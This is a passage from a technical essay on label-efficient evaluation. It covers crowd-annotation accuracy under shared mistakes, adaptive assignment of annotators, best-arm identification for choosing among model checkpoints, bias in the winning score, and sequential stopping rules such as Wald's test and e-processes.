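| Number of annotators | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, 10% shared mistakes |
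|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 87.3% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 89.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.0% |

With three annotators, the shared mistakes make almost no difference. But they keep accuracy below 90% however many annotators are added, so the group can never match the expert, who is 90% accurate.

Shared mistakes raise agreement rates, which makes annotators look more accurate than they are. Any two of these annotators agree on 69% of items, compared with 58% if their mistakes were independent. A company that applied the one-coin formula would conclude that each is right 81% of the time. Testing them on items with known answers would show the true figure of 70%, unless whoever wrote the answers relied on the same guideline.

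The usual theory of crowd labeling partly avoids the issue by how it defines a correct answer. Karger and colleagues suggest that the buyer can define the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say, and Khetan and Oh (2016) adopt that definition in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*. A mistake shared by most annotators then counts as the right answer. The guarantees below therefore describe how cheaply a buyer can learn the crowd's opinion, which may still be wrong about a dose.

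### How many annotators per item?

Karger and colleagues consider a platform where workers arrive one at a time, label a batch of items and never return. They summarize the crowd's quality as q, the average of (2p − 1)² across workers, where p is a worker's probability of labeling an item correctly. q is 1 if everyone is always right, 0.64 if everyone is right 90% of the time, 0.16 at 70%, and 0 if everyone guesses.

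Their method assigns items to batches at random before any labels arrive, with the same number of workers for every item and the same number of items for every worker. It then repeatedly updates two sets of scores. Workers who agree with the current verdicts gain weight, and the new weights change the verdicts. To get the share of wrong verdicts down to ε, the method needs on the order of

(1/q) × ln(1/ε)

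labels per item, and for the worst crowd of a given quality, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Majority voting can need on the order of 1/q² instead. If one worker in ten is always right and the rest guess, q is 0.1, so the two figures differ by a factor of ten before constants, because a majority vote gives the guessers as much weight as the good worker.

The guarantee requires many equally difficult items and workers who are better than chance on average and who each label more than about 1/q items. If each worker labels fewer, there is too little evidence about each worker, and the number of labels needed per item can again rise to the order of 1/q². The lower and upper bounds also have very different constants. For q = 0.3 and ε = 1%, the proofs show that about 7 labels per item are necessary in the worst case and that 565 are enough. In a test where 28 Amazon Mechanical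 Turk workers answered 50 questions about which colors looked more alike, the method began to beat majority voting at around eight labels per item.

Karger and colleagues also proved that choosing items based on earlier answers saves at most a constant factor in the worst case. They say this is because the buyer can't rehire good workers, and conclude that adaptive methods need a reliable reputation system to be fully effective. A company with its own doctors can rehire them, so this result gives it little reason to fix all assignments in advance.

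Khetan and Oh show that adaptivity can help even with workers who never return, if some items are harder than others. Let θ again be the share of reliable annotators who would call an item positive. They measure an item's clarity by (2θ − 1)², which is 1 when these annotators are unanimous and near 0 when they are almost evenly split. With any fixed assignment, the number of labels needed per item is inversely proportional to the clarity of the hardest items, because no one knows in advance which items those are. With the best adaptive assignment, it is inversely proportional to the harmonic mean of all the items' clarity.

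Suppose a third of the items have clarity 1, a third 1/4 and a third 1/16. The harmonic mean is 3/(1 + 4 + 16) = 1/7, so the theory predicts that adaptivity reduces the number of labels by a factor of 16/7, or about 2.3. The adaptive method labels every item a few times, settles the items whose answers are already confident, and buys more labels for the rest in later rounds. In a simulation with 1,800 items and a crowd in which 30% of workers were always right and the others guessed, it reached an error rate of 0.2% with 180 labels per item, while the fixed version needed 360.

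The proof holds as the number of items grows without limit and the number of labels per item grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items. It also assumes that the buyer knows roughly how difficulty is distributed and can learn the exact average clarity of the items left in each round. The simulation estimated that average from the labels, so the twofold saving doesn't depend on knowing it exactly. But at 180 labels per item, a budget of 300 labels would not cover two items. The company would need far more reliable annotators or a much less demanding error target.

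### Matching annotators to items

Annotators also differ in what they are good at. Suppose there are 100 answers about heart disease and 100 about children's medicines, and each of two doctors has time to label 100. Doctor A labels 95% of the heart answers and 90% of the children's medicine answers correctly, while Doctor B gets 60% and 85% right. If A takes the heart answers and B takes the others, they get 180 right on average, compared with 150 if they swap. A is better at both topics, but A's lead over B is 35 percentage points on the heart answers and only 5 on the others, so assigning A to the heart answers produces more correct labels.

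Ho, Jabbari and Vaughan (2013), in *Adaptive Task Assignment for Crowdsourced Classification*, address this kind of problem with a primal–dual method related to the running prices used for bandits with knapsacks. They describe its assignments as provably near-optimal, and find that adaptive assignment can yield more accurate predictions at a lower cost when workers are diverse. According to Chen and colleagues, the guarantee is for keeping each item's error probability below a set threshold, and the method needs known-answer items to estimate workers' reliability. The company would have to include those items in the cost, and it could need many of them if it has to estimate each doctor's reliability separately for each topic.

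Tran-Thanh, Stein and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Crowdsourcing of Unknown Experts using Multi-Armed Bandits*, treat hiring as a bandit problem. Each worker is an arm with a fee, a limit on the number of tasks and an unknown quality, and the employer wants the highest total quality that the budget can buy. Because of the task limit, the employer can't give every task to the best worker, and so also needs to know who is second and third best. Adding up quality makes sense for jobs such as translation, where each task needs one good result, but less so for repeated labels on one item, where each label changes the value of the next.

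A simple hiring plan is to test everyone first and then use the best. If the workers are close in quality, the loss from choosing the wrong ones is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the test's length, while the cost of the test grows in proportion to its length. The best amount of testing then grows as the two-thirds power of the budget, so a budget eight times as large justifies about four times as much testing. Karger and colleagues cite several methods that look for good workers and then rely on them, but note that researchers had tested these methods only on previously collected data. On an open platform, a worker with a bad record can start again with a new account.

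Chen and colleagues combine the choice of item and annotator in a single policy. They give annotator j a reliability ρⱼ, the probability of giving the same label as a fully reliable annotator would. The probability that annotator j calls item i positive is then

ρⱼθᵢ + (1 − ρⱼ)(1 − θᵢ)

The optimistic knowledge gradient now scores item–annotator pairs instead of items. Each label can change the beliefs about both the item and the annotator. Suppose the company expects an annotator to be 80% reliable, with a prior of Beta(4,1), and the annotator gives a negative label to an item whose θ has a mean of 0.9. The annotator's expected reliability falls to 0.72. If the item's mean had been 0.5, the expected reliability would have stayed at 0.80, because the company's belief about the item would give no evidence of whether the label was right.

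This update also lowers the estimated reliability of a specialist who correctly rejects an answer that everyone else approved, so the specialist may get fewer items afterward. This happens because the model assumes annotators make mistakes independently and therefore treats a lone dissenter as probably wrong.

After one label, the beliefs about the item and the annotator are no longer independent, and exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate these beliefs with separate Beta distributions after every label. Because of this approximation, they could not extend their proof that, with an unlimited budget, every verdict ends up correct.

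In simulations with 50 items and 100 workers of varying reliability, the policy gave more accurate verdicts than uniform sampling, the randomized knowledge gradient and Karger and colleagues' method. On the 800 sentence pairs from the earlier test, labeled by 164 workers, it reached 92.05% accuracy with an average of four labels per pair, 40% of those available. It did much better than the version that treats all workers as identical. Accuracy fell slightly with more labels. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed data set, which meant the policy could not always choose the worker it ranked highest.

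### Language models as annotators

A buyer can also pay language models for labels. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide the purchases among several models. The task is to estimate how well a new way of assigning exercises to students would work, using records from an old way. The records don't show how a student would have done on a different exercise, so the buyer pays a model to predict that.

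Each model has a price, plus a bias and a variance for each combination of student group and exercise type. Xiang and colleagues estimated these biases and variances from 20 predictions. The plan must stay within the budget and include at most one prediction per student record. Real outcomes correct the final estimate, so biased predictions make it noisier but don't shift it on average.

Even so, a biased source may help only up to a point. Suppose a buyer averages four real outcomes, each with variance 4, with predictions that have the same variance but are one unit too high. The expected squared error of the average is 1 without predictions and 0.75 with four of them. With more predictions, it rises back toward 1 because the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance. Xiang and colleagues also identify the opposite case, in which a noisy source with little bias increases the error at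 first and reduces it only in a large batch. A greedy buyer would never start that batch, just as a buyer using the knowledge gradient would decline the first of two useful reviews.

The main experiment used records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system, and predictions from Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the expected squared error on a common scale.

| How the buyer allocates the budget | Error |
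|---|---|
| No predictions | 88.61 |
| Greedy, largest gain | 79.71 |
| Greedy, largest gain per unit of cost | 79.20 |
| Joint plan for all purchases | 79.06 |

On the tutoring data, the joint plan reduced the error by 10.8% compared with buying nothing, but by less than 0.2% compared with the better greedy rule, so the choice of allocation method hardly mattered. In a synthetic test built around sources that are harmful at first, the joint plan beat the better greedy rule by 1.5%. The students' outcomes in the tutoring data were partly generated by a formula, and Xiang and colleagues leave tests with human annotators to future work.

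The joint plan can mix sources so that their biases cancel. If one model's predictions are two units too high and another's are two units too low, a mix with equal numbers of predictions from each has no bias on average. If both are too high, mixing them doesn't remove the bias.

Shared mistakes are more dangerous when model ratings determine which items human experts see. Suppose two model judges each rate the medical company's 10,000 answers, each is right 90% of the time, and the company sends an answer to a doctor only if the judges disagree. The table compares fully independent mistakes with a case where both judges are wrong on the same 5% of answers and make independent mistakes on the rest.

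| | Independent mistakes | 5% shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent to doctors | 1,800 | 947 |
| Wrong verdicts on which the judges agree | 100 | 526 |

The shared mistakes halve the doctors' workload, but five times as many errors go undetected. A company that tracked only the disagreement rate would think its judges had improved.

Finding out whether the judges' errors are shared or independent requires expert labels on some answers where the judges agree. Doctors who check 100 of these at random should find about six wrong verdicts if the errors are shared and about one if they are independent. This uses a third of a 300-label budget, and the other 200 labels cover only about a fifth of the disagreements. The check also works only to the extent that the doctors don't make the same mistake as the models.

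## How can a few labels pick the best model?

A company often finishes development with several candidates and must choose one. The candidates may be different models, checkpoints (copies of one model saved at different points in its training) or a single model with different prompts. If each candidate is an arm and each label is a doctor's grade on one of its outputs, this is the fixed-budget problem of identifying the best arm. The best Bayesian plan is too large to compute for hundreds of labels and many candidates, but simple rules can drop weak candidates early and use the saved labels on the strong ones.

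### Dropping candidates in rounds

Suppose the company has eight checkpoints and can pay for 960 grades of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". An even split gives each checkpoint 120. Sequential halving, which comes from Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, works as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds. Halving eight checkpoints three times leaves one, so there are three rounds of 320 grades.
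2. In each round, buy the same number of grades for every remaining checkpoint.
3. At the end of the round, drop the half with the lowest shares of acceptable answers.
4. Choose the checkpoint that remains after the last round.

The company buys 40 grades each for eight checkpoints, then 80 more each for four of them, then 160 more each for two. Each finalist has 280 grades, more than twice as many as under the even split.

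Successive rejects, an earlier rule by Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, drops one candidate at a time. With K candidates and n labels, every candidate still in the race has received

(n − K) / (L × j) labels, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

by the time the rule cuts the field from j candidates to j − 1. For eight checkpoints, L is 2.22. The table shows how many grades each checkpoint gets, after rounding up.

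| Checkpoint | Even split | Successive rejects | Sequential halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to leave | 120 | 54 | 40 |
| Second | 120 | 62 | 40 |
| Third | 120 | 72 | 40 |
| Fourth | 120 | 86 | 40 |
| Fifth | 120 | 108 | 120 |
| Sixth | 120 | 144 | 120 |
| Each finalist | 120 | 215 | 280 |

Sequential halving is the bolder rule, since it discards half the field on 40 grades each. Neither rule needs a prior or any tuning.

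The benefit grows with the number of candidates. With three assistants and 300 labels, successive rejects gives 75 labels to the first assistant eliminated and 112 to each of the others, which is close to 100 each. With two candidates, it splits the labels evenly.

### Gaps and hardness

A candidate's gap, Δ, is the difference between the best candidate's true rate and its own. Telling two candidates apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² labels. Audibert and colleagues extend this to many candidates by adding up the terms:

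H₁ = Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²

H₁ measures how hard the problem is. It is roughly the number of labels a good policy needs to have a reasonable chance of finding the best candidate. The best candidate also has a term in H₁, which uses the smallest gap.

Suppose the best of eight checkpoints gives acceptable answers 80% of the time, the second 75% and the other six 60%. The second trails the best by 0.05 and the others trail it by 0.2, so H₁ = 400 + 400 + 6 × 25 = 950. An even split needs on the order of K divided by the square of the smallest gap, or 8 / 0.05² = 3,200, because it gives each weak checkpoint as many labels as each of the two strong ones.

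For this example, a normal approximation gives the following chances of picking the wrong checkpoint with 960 grades:

| Rule | Chance of a wrong pick |
|---|---|
| Even split | 18% |
| Successive rejects | 11% |
| Sequential halving | 8% |

The proven guarantee for successive rejects uses a related measure, H₂, which is the largest value of i/Δᵢ² when the candidates are ranked from best to worst. The probability of a wrong pick is at most

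K(K − 1)/2 × exp(−(n − K)/(L × H₂))

The proof shows the reason for the schedule. Suppose the best checkpoint is eliminated when j remain, itself included. Only K − j checkpoints were eliminated earlier, so at least one with a gap of Δⱼ or more remains, and its measured rate must have matched or beaten the best checkpoint's. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their true values, any one such reversal has a probability of at most exp(−(n − K)Δⱼ²/(L × j)). By the definition of H₂, this is never more than the exponential in the guarantee. Adding the bound over all K(K − 1)/2 possible reversals gives the guarantee.

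In the example, H₂ is 800, and at 960 labels the formula gives an upper bound of about 16 on the probability of error. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, although the real chance of error is about 11%. The formula guarantees a chance of error below 5% only from about 11,200 labels, when about 1,700 would be enough. The bound is therefore useful for judging how the difficulty changes with the gaps, but not for deciding how many labels to buy.

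Audibert and colleagues ran simulations with 4 to 30 arms and budgets close to H₁. Successive rejects made substantially fewer errors than an even split in every case. An adaptive rule that estimates the hardness while sampling did even better, but it has no comparable guarantee. They suspect that successive rejects is too rigid, because it keeps sampling an arm until the end of the phase even when that arm is clearly the next to be rejected.

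### When a near-tie matters

The two strongest checkpoints contribute 800 of the 950 in H₁. If the second one's rate were 79% instead of 75%, H₁ would rise to 20,150, and over 99% of it would come from those two. Nearly all the difficulty would then be in telling apart two checkpoints whose rates differ by one percentage point.

When the labels can't separate the finalists, picking the wrong one usually does little harm. With 280 grades for each finalist, the company picks the wrong one about 38% of the time if the gap is 0.01, and about 8% of the time if it is 0.05. The expected loss, which is the chance of a wrong pick multiplied by the gap, is about 0.4 percentage points in both cases. It peaks at only 0.6 points, when the gap is about 0.026.

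A fixed-confidence buyer still has to determine which finalist is better, even when they are nearly tied. If their shares of acceptable answers differ by one percentage point, and each gets the same number of grades, it takes about 8,800 grades per finalist to reduce the chance of picking the wrong one to 5%. A near-tie also matters if the winner will answer a million questions, since one percentage point is then 10,000 bad answers. Two checkpoints can also have the same share of acceptable answers while one makes far more dangerous mistakes. More grades of the same kind won't reveal that difference, so the company would do better to use its remaining labels on questions about doses.

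### What the theory hasn't settled

The factor L in the guarantee for successive rejects grows with the logarithm of the number of arms. Audibert and colleagues also proved a limit on what any policy can achieve, even one that knows all the rates but not which arm has which. That limit doesn't contain L. Karnin and colleagues narrowed the gap between what policies achieve and the known limits to a factor that grows as the logarithm of a logarithm.

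Carpentier and Locatelli showed in 2016 that part of the gap is unavoidable. According to Balagopalan and colleagues, the 2016 result identifies a set of problems on which fixed-budget policies must use more labels than fixed-confidence ones by a logarithmic factor. The extra labels seem to be needed because the hardness isn't known in advance. UCB-E, another policy that Audibert and colleagues propose, avoids the factor if H₁ is supplied. It samples the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its rate. If the supplied H₁ is too high, UCB-E explores too little and may abandon the best arm after an unlucky start.

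Qin asked in 2022 whether the fixed-budget problem has a "complexity". This would be a number for each set of rates that limits how fast any policy's error can fall as the budget grows, and a single policy would have to reach that limit for every set of rates. Garivier and Kaufmann proved in 2016 that the fixed-confidence problem has such a number in the limit of very small error probabilities.

Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, proves that with three or more arms the answer is no. The proof compares policies with a "static oracle", which knows all the rates, divides the budget in the best fixed proportions and never adapts. For any policy whose error eventually vanishes on every problem, there is some problem on which it needs at least

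1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², summed over j from 3 to K,

times as many labels as the oracle for the same very small error. That is 17% more for three arms and 67% more for eight. The result covers yes-or-no grades.

The argument starts from a baseline problem and builds variants of it, each with a different best arm. In one variant the baseline's top two arms swap places, and in each of the others an arm ranked lower in the baseline is best. Under any variant, an unlucky run of labels can look like the baseline, and during such a run the policy can't distinguish between the variants. Labels that would identify one variant don't help identify another. Since the shares of the budget must add up to one, at least one variant gets too few labels.

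This is compatible with Balagopalan and colleagues' result that a fixed budget is no harder than fixed confidence, because their result ignores logarithmic factors and they don't claim that any policy is best on every problem. Their conversion starts each run from scratch, which wastes labels on small problems. In one of their simulations, with 32 arms and known noise levels, the conversion beat sequential halving at every budget shown except the smallest, 1,000 pulls.

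The open questions matter little to a company choosing among eight checkpoints. No rule is best for every set of rates, but there is good support for elimination over splitting the labels evenly. Goldberger cites a 2025 result by Imbens and colleagues, whose elimination rule dominates the even split when there are three or more arms and rewards are normal with equal variance.

### Grades and reference answers

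All of these rules assume that each label gives information about only one candidate, as it does when a doctor grades an output. But a doctor can also write the correct answer to a question, and a computer can then compare every candidate's output with it. Each reference answer scores all eight checkpoints, so the company has to decide which questions to send to the doctor rather than which checkpoint to test.

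Scoring all candidates on the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the two best checkpoints are both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on 15%. Only the better one is right on another 10%, and only the other is right on the remaining 5%. Their rates are 80% and 75%, as before, but the 85% of questions where they do equally well no longer add noise to the difference. With 120 reference answers, the chance of ranking these two wrongly is about 8%, the same as with sequential halving and 960 grades. Using reference answers is therefore cheaper here if each one costs less than eight times as much as a grade.

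A company that can only buy grades can still get part of this benefit by giving the remaining checkpoints the same questions in each round. With 280 shared questions, the chance of misranking the finalists falls from about 8% to 1.5%. If two checkpoints give the same answer to a question, one grade covers both.

Reference answers work best when the correct answer is short, such as a number or a diagnosis. For longer text, developers use automatic similarity measures such as ROUGE, which counts overlapping words. An answer with a dose of 50 mg can share almost all its words with a reference answer with a dose of 5 mg, so a medical company couldn't rely on word overlap to score advice about doses.

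### Choosing the questions

In 2024, several groups tried to make evaluation cheaper by using fewer questions. Polo et al. and Vivek et al. used small subsets of annotated data. Methods that condense a benchmark this way need existing answers, so they don't help a company whose own questions have none. Ashury-Tahan et al. chose which outputs to annotate, but compared only two models.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents Select-LLM, a method that handles any number of candidates. Select-LLM keeps a probability for each model that it is the best, starting with equal probabilities. It picks the question on which two models, drawn at random according to these probabilities, would give the least similar answers on average. This rule approximates expected information gain about which model is best.

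For example, suppose models A and B each have a 0.45 probability of being the best model, and C has 0.10. On question 1, A and B give the same answer and only C differs. On question 2, A and C give the same answer and only B differs. If identical answers count as 1 and different ones as 0, the expected similarity is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 for question 1 and 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 for question 2. The method requests the reference answer for question 2, which has the lower expected similarity, and that answer will separate the two likely winners, A and B.

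It then multiplies each model's probability by e^(s/τ), where s is the similarity between the model's answer and the reference, and rescales the results to sum to one. τ controls how much a single reference answer shifts the probabilities. With τ = 1 and a reference that matches B, B's probability rises to 0.69 and A's falls to 0.25. The method chooses τ without using labels, by simulating the selection with the models' similarity to one another in place of the true scores.

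Like BALD, this rule ignores questions on which all the plausible candidates agree. That is harmless when choosing between them, because a mistake that every candidate makes can't affect which one is best. Shared mistakes would matter for a release decision, which depends on how good the winner is.

Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets, including mathematics, translation and summarization, using stored outputs from 156 models. For each dataset they drew 1,000 random pools of 200 to 1,000 questions and counted the labels needed to find the best model in every pool. Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method. On 17 of the datasets, the strongest competitor was a method that picks the questions on which the models agree least, without considering which models could still be the best. Much of the saving therefore probably comes from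 concentrating on the models most likely to be best.

Finding the best model in all 1,000 pools is hard, and much of the effort goes into separating models with nearly equal scores. When any model within 1% of the best score counted as a success, Select-LLM still needed fewer labels on 22 of the 23 datasets and about the same number on the other.

The method is less safe with very few labels. Durmazkeser and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When it had just enough labels to find the best model 70% of the time, its choice scored at least 14.4% below the best model in the worst 5% of pools, compared with 2.4% when the same number of questions were chosen at random. The difference disappeared once it had enough labels to find the best model 80% of the time. A company with a small budget could guard against a poor choice by starting with some random questions.

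The study assumes a reliable reference answer for every question. It doesn't cover human preferences, and the method has no stopping rule or theoretical guarantee.

Questions from live users need a different method, because the company has to decide whether to label each one as it arrives. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that buys each reference answer with some probability. That probability depends on how much the models' scores would differ if one of their own answers were the correct one, and on how uncertain it still is which model is best. As in label-efficient prediction, the method divides each model's loss on a labeled question by the probability of buying that label.

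They tested this on ten datasets with more than 130 candidates, some of which were the same model with different prompts. To identify the best candidate reliably, the method needed up to 71.67% fewer labels than the best competitor. The results were weaker when a nearly best candidate was good enough:

| Acceptable shortfall from the best score | Datasets with fewer labels | No difference | More labels |
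|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

So a company that would accept a shortfall of 2.5% can't count on the method to need fewer labels. In the two bad cases, it needed 20% and 28% more than its best competitor. Much of its advantage comes from separating nearly equal candidates, which is often the least valuable part of the work.

### Why the winner's score is too high

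Whichever method the company uses, the winner's measured score is likely to be too high, because choosing the highest score favors candidates that were lucky with their questions as well as those that are good. Suppose all eight checkpoints have a true rate of 80% and each gets 120 grades. The standard error of each measured rate is 3.7 percentage points, and the highest of the eight is on average about 5 points above the truth. The company would report a winner at about 85%. If its release standard were 82%, the checkpoint would seem to pass easily, even though its true rate is below the standard.

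More candidates make the bias worse. Prompts are quick to write, so a developer may well test 100 of them. If each has a true rate of 80% and gets 100 grades, the winner will score about 89%. More labels per candidate and a clear lead both reduce the bias. In the earlier example, with true rates of 80%, 75% and 60%, splitting the labels evenly overstates the winner's rate by about 1.4 points.

Elimination rules have the same bias. When sequential halving is run on eight equally good checkpoints, the winner's score over all 280 of its grades is up to 3.4 points too high on average. The losers' scores are too low because each was eliminated after unlucky results. The four eliminated in the first round score about 4.6 points below their true rate on average. A table of all eight final scores would show large differences between equally good checkpoints.

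Picking the highest score is still a reasonable way to choose among candidates with equal numbers of labels. The problem above matters when someone uses the score for another purpose, such as a release decision or a published claim.

The company can remove this bias by grading the winner again on questions that weren't used to select it. Luck on the old questions doesn't carry over, so the new score is unbiased. The company has to leave the old grades out of that score, because averaging them in would bring back part of the bias.

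Setting labels aside for the fresh test makes picking the best model only slightly less reliable. If the company keeps 200 of its 960 grades for the test, sequential halving has 760 left. In the earlier example, this raises the chance of a wrong pick from about 8% to 10% and the expected loss by about 0.1 percentage points. The 200 grades give the company an unbiased score with a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

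The new questions should be a random sample of what users ask. Select-LLM picks questions on which the candidates disagree, so even a candidate that wasn't lucky may score quite differently on them than in use. Dividing by the selection probability, as Turrin and colleagues do, corrects for the choice of questions but not for the choice of the winner, while a fresh random sample corrects for both.

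The fresh score is unbiased only if the company tests one candidate and accepts the result. If the winner scores poorly and the company tests the runner-up, then the third, and reports the best result, the reported score is biased again because it was chosen for being the highest.

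## When should labeling stop?

Using the results to decide when to stop labeling can bias a score, as it does when a company keeps testing candidates until one passes. But stopping early when the results are clear can save many labels, as long as the company chooses a suitable stopping rule beforehand.

The optimal rule is to continue while the expected value of continuing exceeds its cost. Let g(s) be the expected payoff of the best decision the buyer could make now, with posterior s, and let c be the price of a label. Then

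V(s) = max[ g(s), E V(s′) − c ]

where s′ is the posterior after the next label. The buyer stops when g(s) is at least as large as the other term. As in the Bellman equation for a fixed budget, V(s′) includes the value of every later label.

### Wald's test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test solves one case exactly, the choice between two hypotheses. Suppose an assistant is good if 5% of its answers are unacceptable and bad if 20% are, and the company accepts a 5% risk of error either way. After each label it updates the ratio

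Λ = P(labels so far, if bad) / P(labels so far, if good)

The likelihood ratio Λ starts at 1. An unacceptable answer multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and an acceptable one by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842. Wald's limits are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α and β are the error risks. With both risks set at 0.05, the limits are 19 and 1/19. The company rejects the assistant if Λ reaches 19, passes it if Λ falls to 1/19, and otherwise buys another label.

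| Labels so far | Latest verdict | Λ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | acceptable, like the first three | 0.50 |
| 5 | unacceptable | 2.01 |
| 6 | acceptable | 1.69 |
| 7 | unacceptable | 6.78 |
| 8 | acceptable | 5.71 |
| 9 | unacceptable | 22.8 |

The company rejects this assistant after nine labels. It would have passed one with 18 acceptable answers in a row.

On average, the test takes about 31 labels if the assistant is good and 23 if it is bad. A test with a preset sample size needs 50 labels to keep both risks below 5%. If the labels are independent and the true rate is one of the two being tested, no test with equally low risks needs fewer labels on average. If the true rate is between them, such as 11%, the average rises to well over 40, and some runs need more than 50.

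Wald's test also solves the equation above when each kind of error has a fixed cost and every label has the same price. The buyer keeps buying labels while the posterior probability of "bad" stays between two limits. The limits stay fixed because each label changes nothing about the remaining decision except the posterior. With a cap of 300 labels, the limits would move closer together as the labels ran out.

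### Why the easy rule stops too early

Kapoor and colleagues used a simpler rule, which is to stop when the next label is worth less than its price. To avoid stopping too early, a buyer has to look further ahead at some prices than at others.

In the release decision, suppose the probability of a flaw is 0.02 and each review costs 0.40 units. The table compares releasing the model immediately with the best plan that starts with a review.

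| Most reviews the plan may use | Expected gain, after paying for reviews |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.03 |
| 3 | −0.03 |
| 4 | +0.05 |
| No limit | +0.08 |

A company that looks three reviews ahead still would not buy the first one. If it looks four ahead, the first review is worth buying because the company can check a flag more thoroughly. For example, if the first two reviews both raise flags, two clean reviews afterward would lower the probability of a flaw to 6%, and the company could still release the model. The plan uses only 1.25 reviews on average because the first is usually clean.

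Two quick checks can make the long calculation unnecessary. The company should buy the next label if that label alone is worth more than its price, and stop if even perfect information is worth less than that price. Here the next label alone is worth 0 and perfect information is worth 0.80, so at a price of 0.40 neither check settles the decision and the company has to look ahead.

The easy rule, which is to stop when the next label isn't worth its price, is exact if no later label can then be worth buying. This holds when estimating an average with known variance A. The expected squared error after n labels is A/n, so the next label reduces it by A/(n(n + 1)) regardless of what the labels turn out to be, and this reduction shrinks as n grows.

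### Bounding what more labels could gain

Guha's 2026 preprint gives a tighter version of the second check for choosing among several assistants. This version subtracts the posterior mean of the current favorite from an upper limit on the expected quality that any policy could reach with the remaining budget. If the difference is at most r, stopping raises the expected simple regret by at most r. The limit comes from a relaxed problem in which spending must stay within the budget only on average. The test works with any method of choosing labels. If the limit is too loose, the only harm is that the company stops later than necessary.

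The value of perfect information ignores the budget, so it can be far higher than the certified upper bound on the gain from further testing. In Guha's example, a company has an assistant with a known quality of 0.6 and 10,000 untested alternatives, each perfect with probability 0.001 and otherwise worthless. The company has a budget of 1,000 labels but can switch between assistants only ten times. Perfect information would be worth about 0.4, while the certified bound is 0.004. Without the limit on switches, the bound would rise to 0.4, although the best policy would gain only about 0.25.

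The certificate relies on correct priors and, like Guha's selection methods, on independent arms.

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the stopping rule from Pandora's box to searches for the best setting of an expensive system. The search stops when no untested setting has an expected improvement greater than the cost of testing it. The paper proves that, with either of two matching methods for choosing settings, the expected total of regret and testing costs is no higher than if the search had stopped after its first test. This guarantee is weak, but many other combinations of selection and stopping rules failed to meet it in the paper's experiments.

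The rule accounts for only the next test. This does less harm here than in the release decision, because one test fully reveals a setting's value, while one review leaves doubt. The rule can still undervalue a test that is useful mainly for what it reveals about neighboring settings. Xie and colleagues also found that unstable early estimates can trigger a stop by accident, so they block stopping during the first 20 tests.

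On 35 tasks of tuning machine-learning models, their rule ranked in the top three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 of them, depending on the selection method and the cost of testing. On two image-classification tasks from another benchmark, simpler rules that stop when progress stalls did better. These experiments involved no human labels.

### The danger of repeated checking

Guha notes that checking his certificate after every label adds no error. A correct posterior already accounts for everything observed, whatever made the buyer stop. Repeated checking does add error to ordinary significance tests, because their error rates are calculated for a single look at the data.

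Suppose the company compares two equally good assistants after every 30 labels, up to 300, and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level. The chance that it wrongly declares a winner is about 19%, because each of the ten checks is another opportunity for a random difference to appear significant. With five equally spaced checks the chance would be 14%, and with unlimited labels and checks it approaches 100%.

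*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method, a standard correction from clinical trials, to model evaluation. The method uses the same stricter p-value threshold at every check, chosen so that the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. For ten checks, the threshold is about 1%. The company has to fix the number of checks in advance, and the method assumes independent observations and roughly normal averages.

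### Tests that remain valid at every look

A company that doesn't want to plan its checks can treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose it wants to show that more than 80% of an assistant's answers are acceptable, and expects the true share to be about 95%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each acceptable answer multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875, and each unacceptable one by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25.

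If the true share is exactly 80%, the bet is fair, since 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1. If the share is lower, the stake tends to shrink. A stake that starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore check after every label and stop when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false pass. If the true share is 95%, this takes about 33 labels on average.

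The running stake is an example of an e-process. The company's guess of 95% affects only how fast the stake grows, so a bad guess wastes labels without raising the risk of a false pass. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same property to decide when a language model should stop generating candidate answers. A reward model sets the bets, and its mistakes make the test less efficient without weakening the guarantee. Unlike Wald's test, this kind of test has no lower limit at which it stops, so the company needs a cap on labels or a second test for rejecting the assistant in case it is bad.

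A confidence sequence extends the idea to estimates. It is a series of intervals, one after each label, built so that with 95% probability every interval in the series contains the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction, which divides the total error risk δ among all possible looks:

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), with the interval after n labels extending √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the average

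The shares δₙ add up to δ, so the company can look as often as it likes. The price is width. This is how the margins compare after 300 labels, using the same basic inequality (Hoeffding's) each time:

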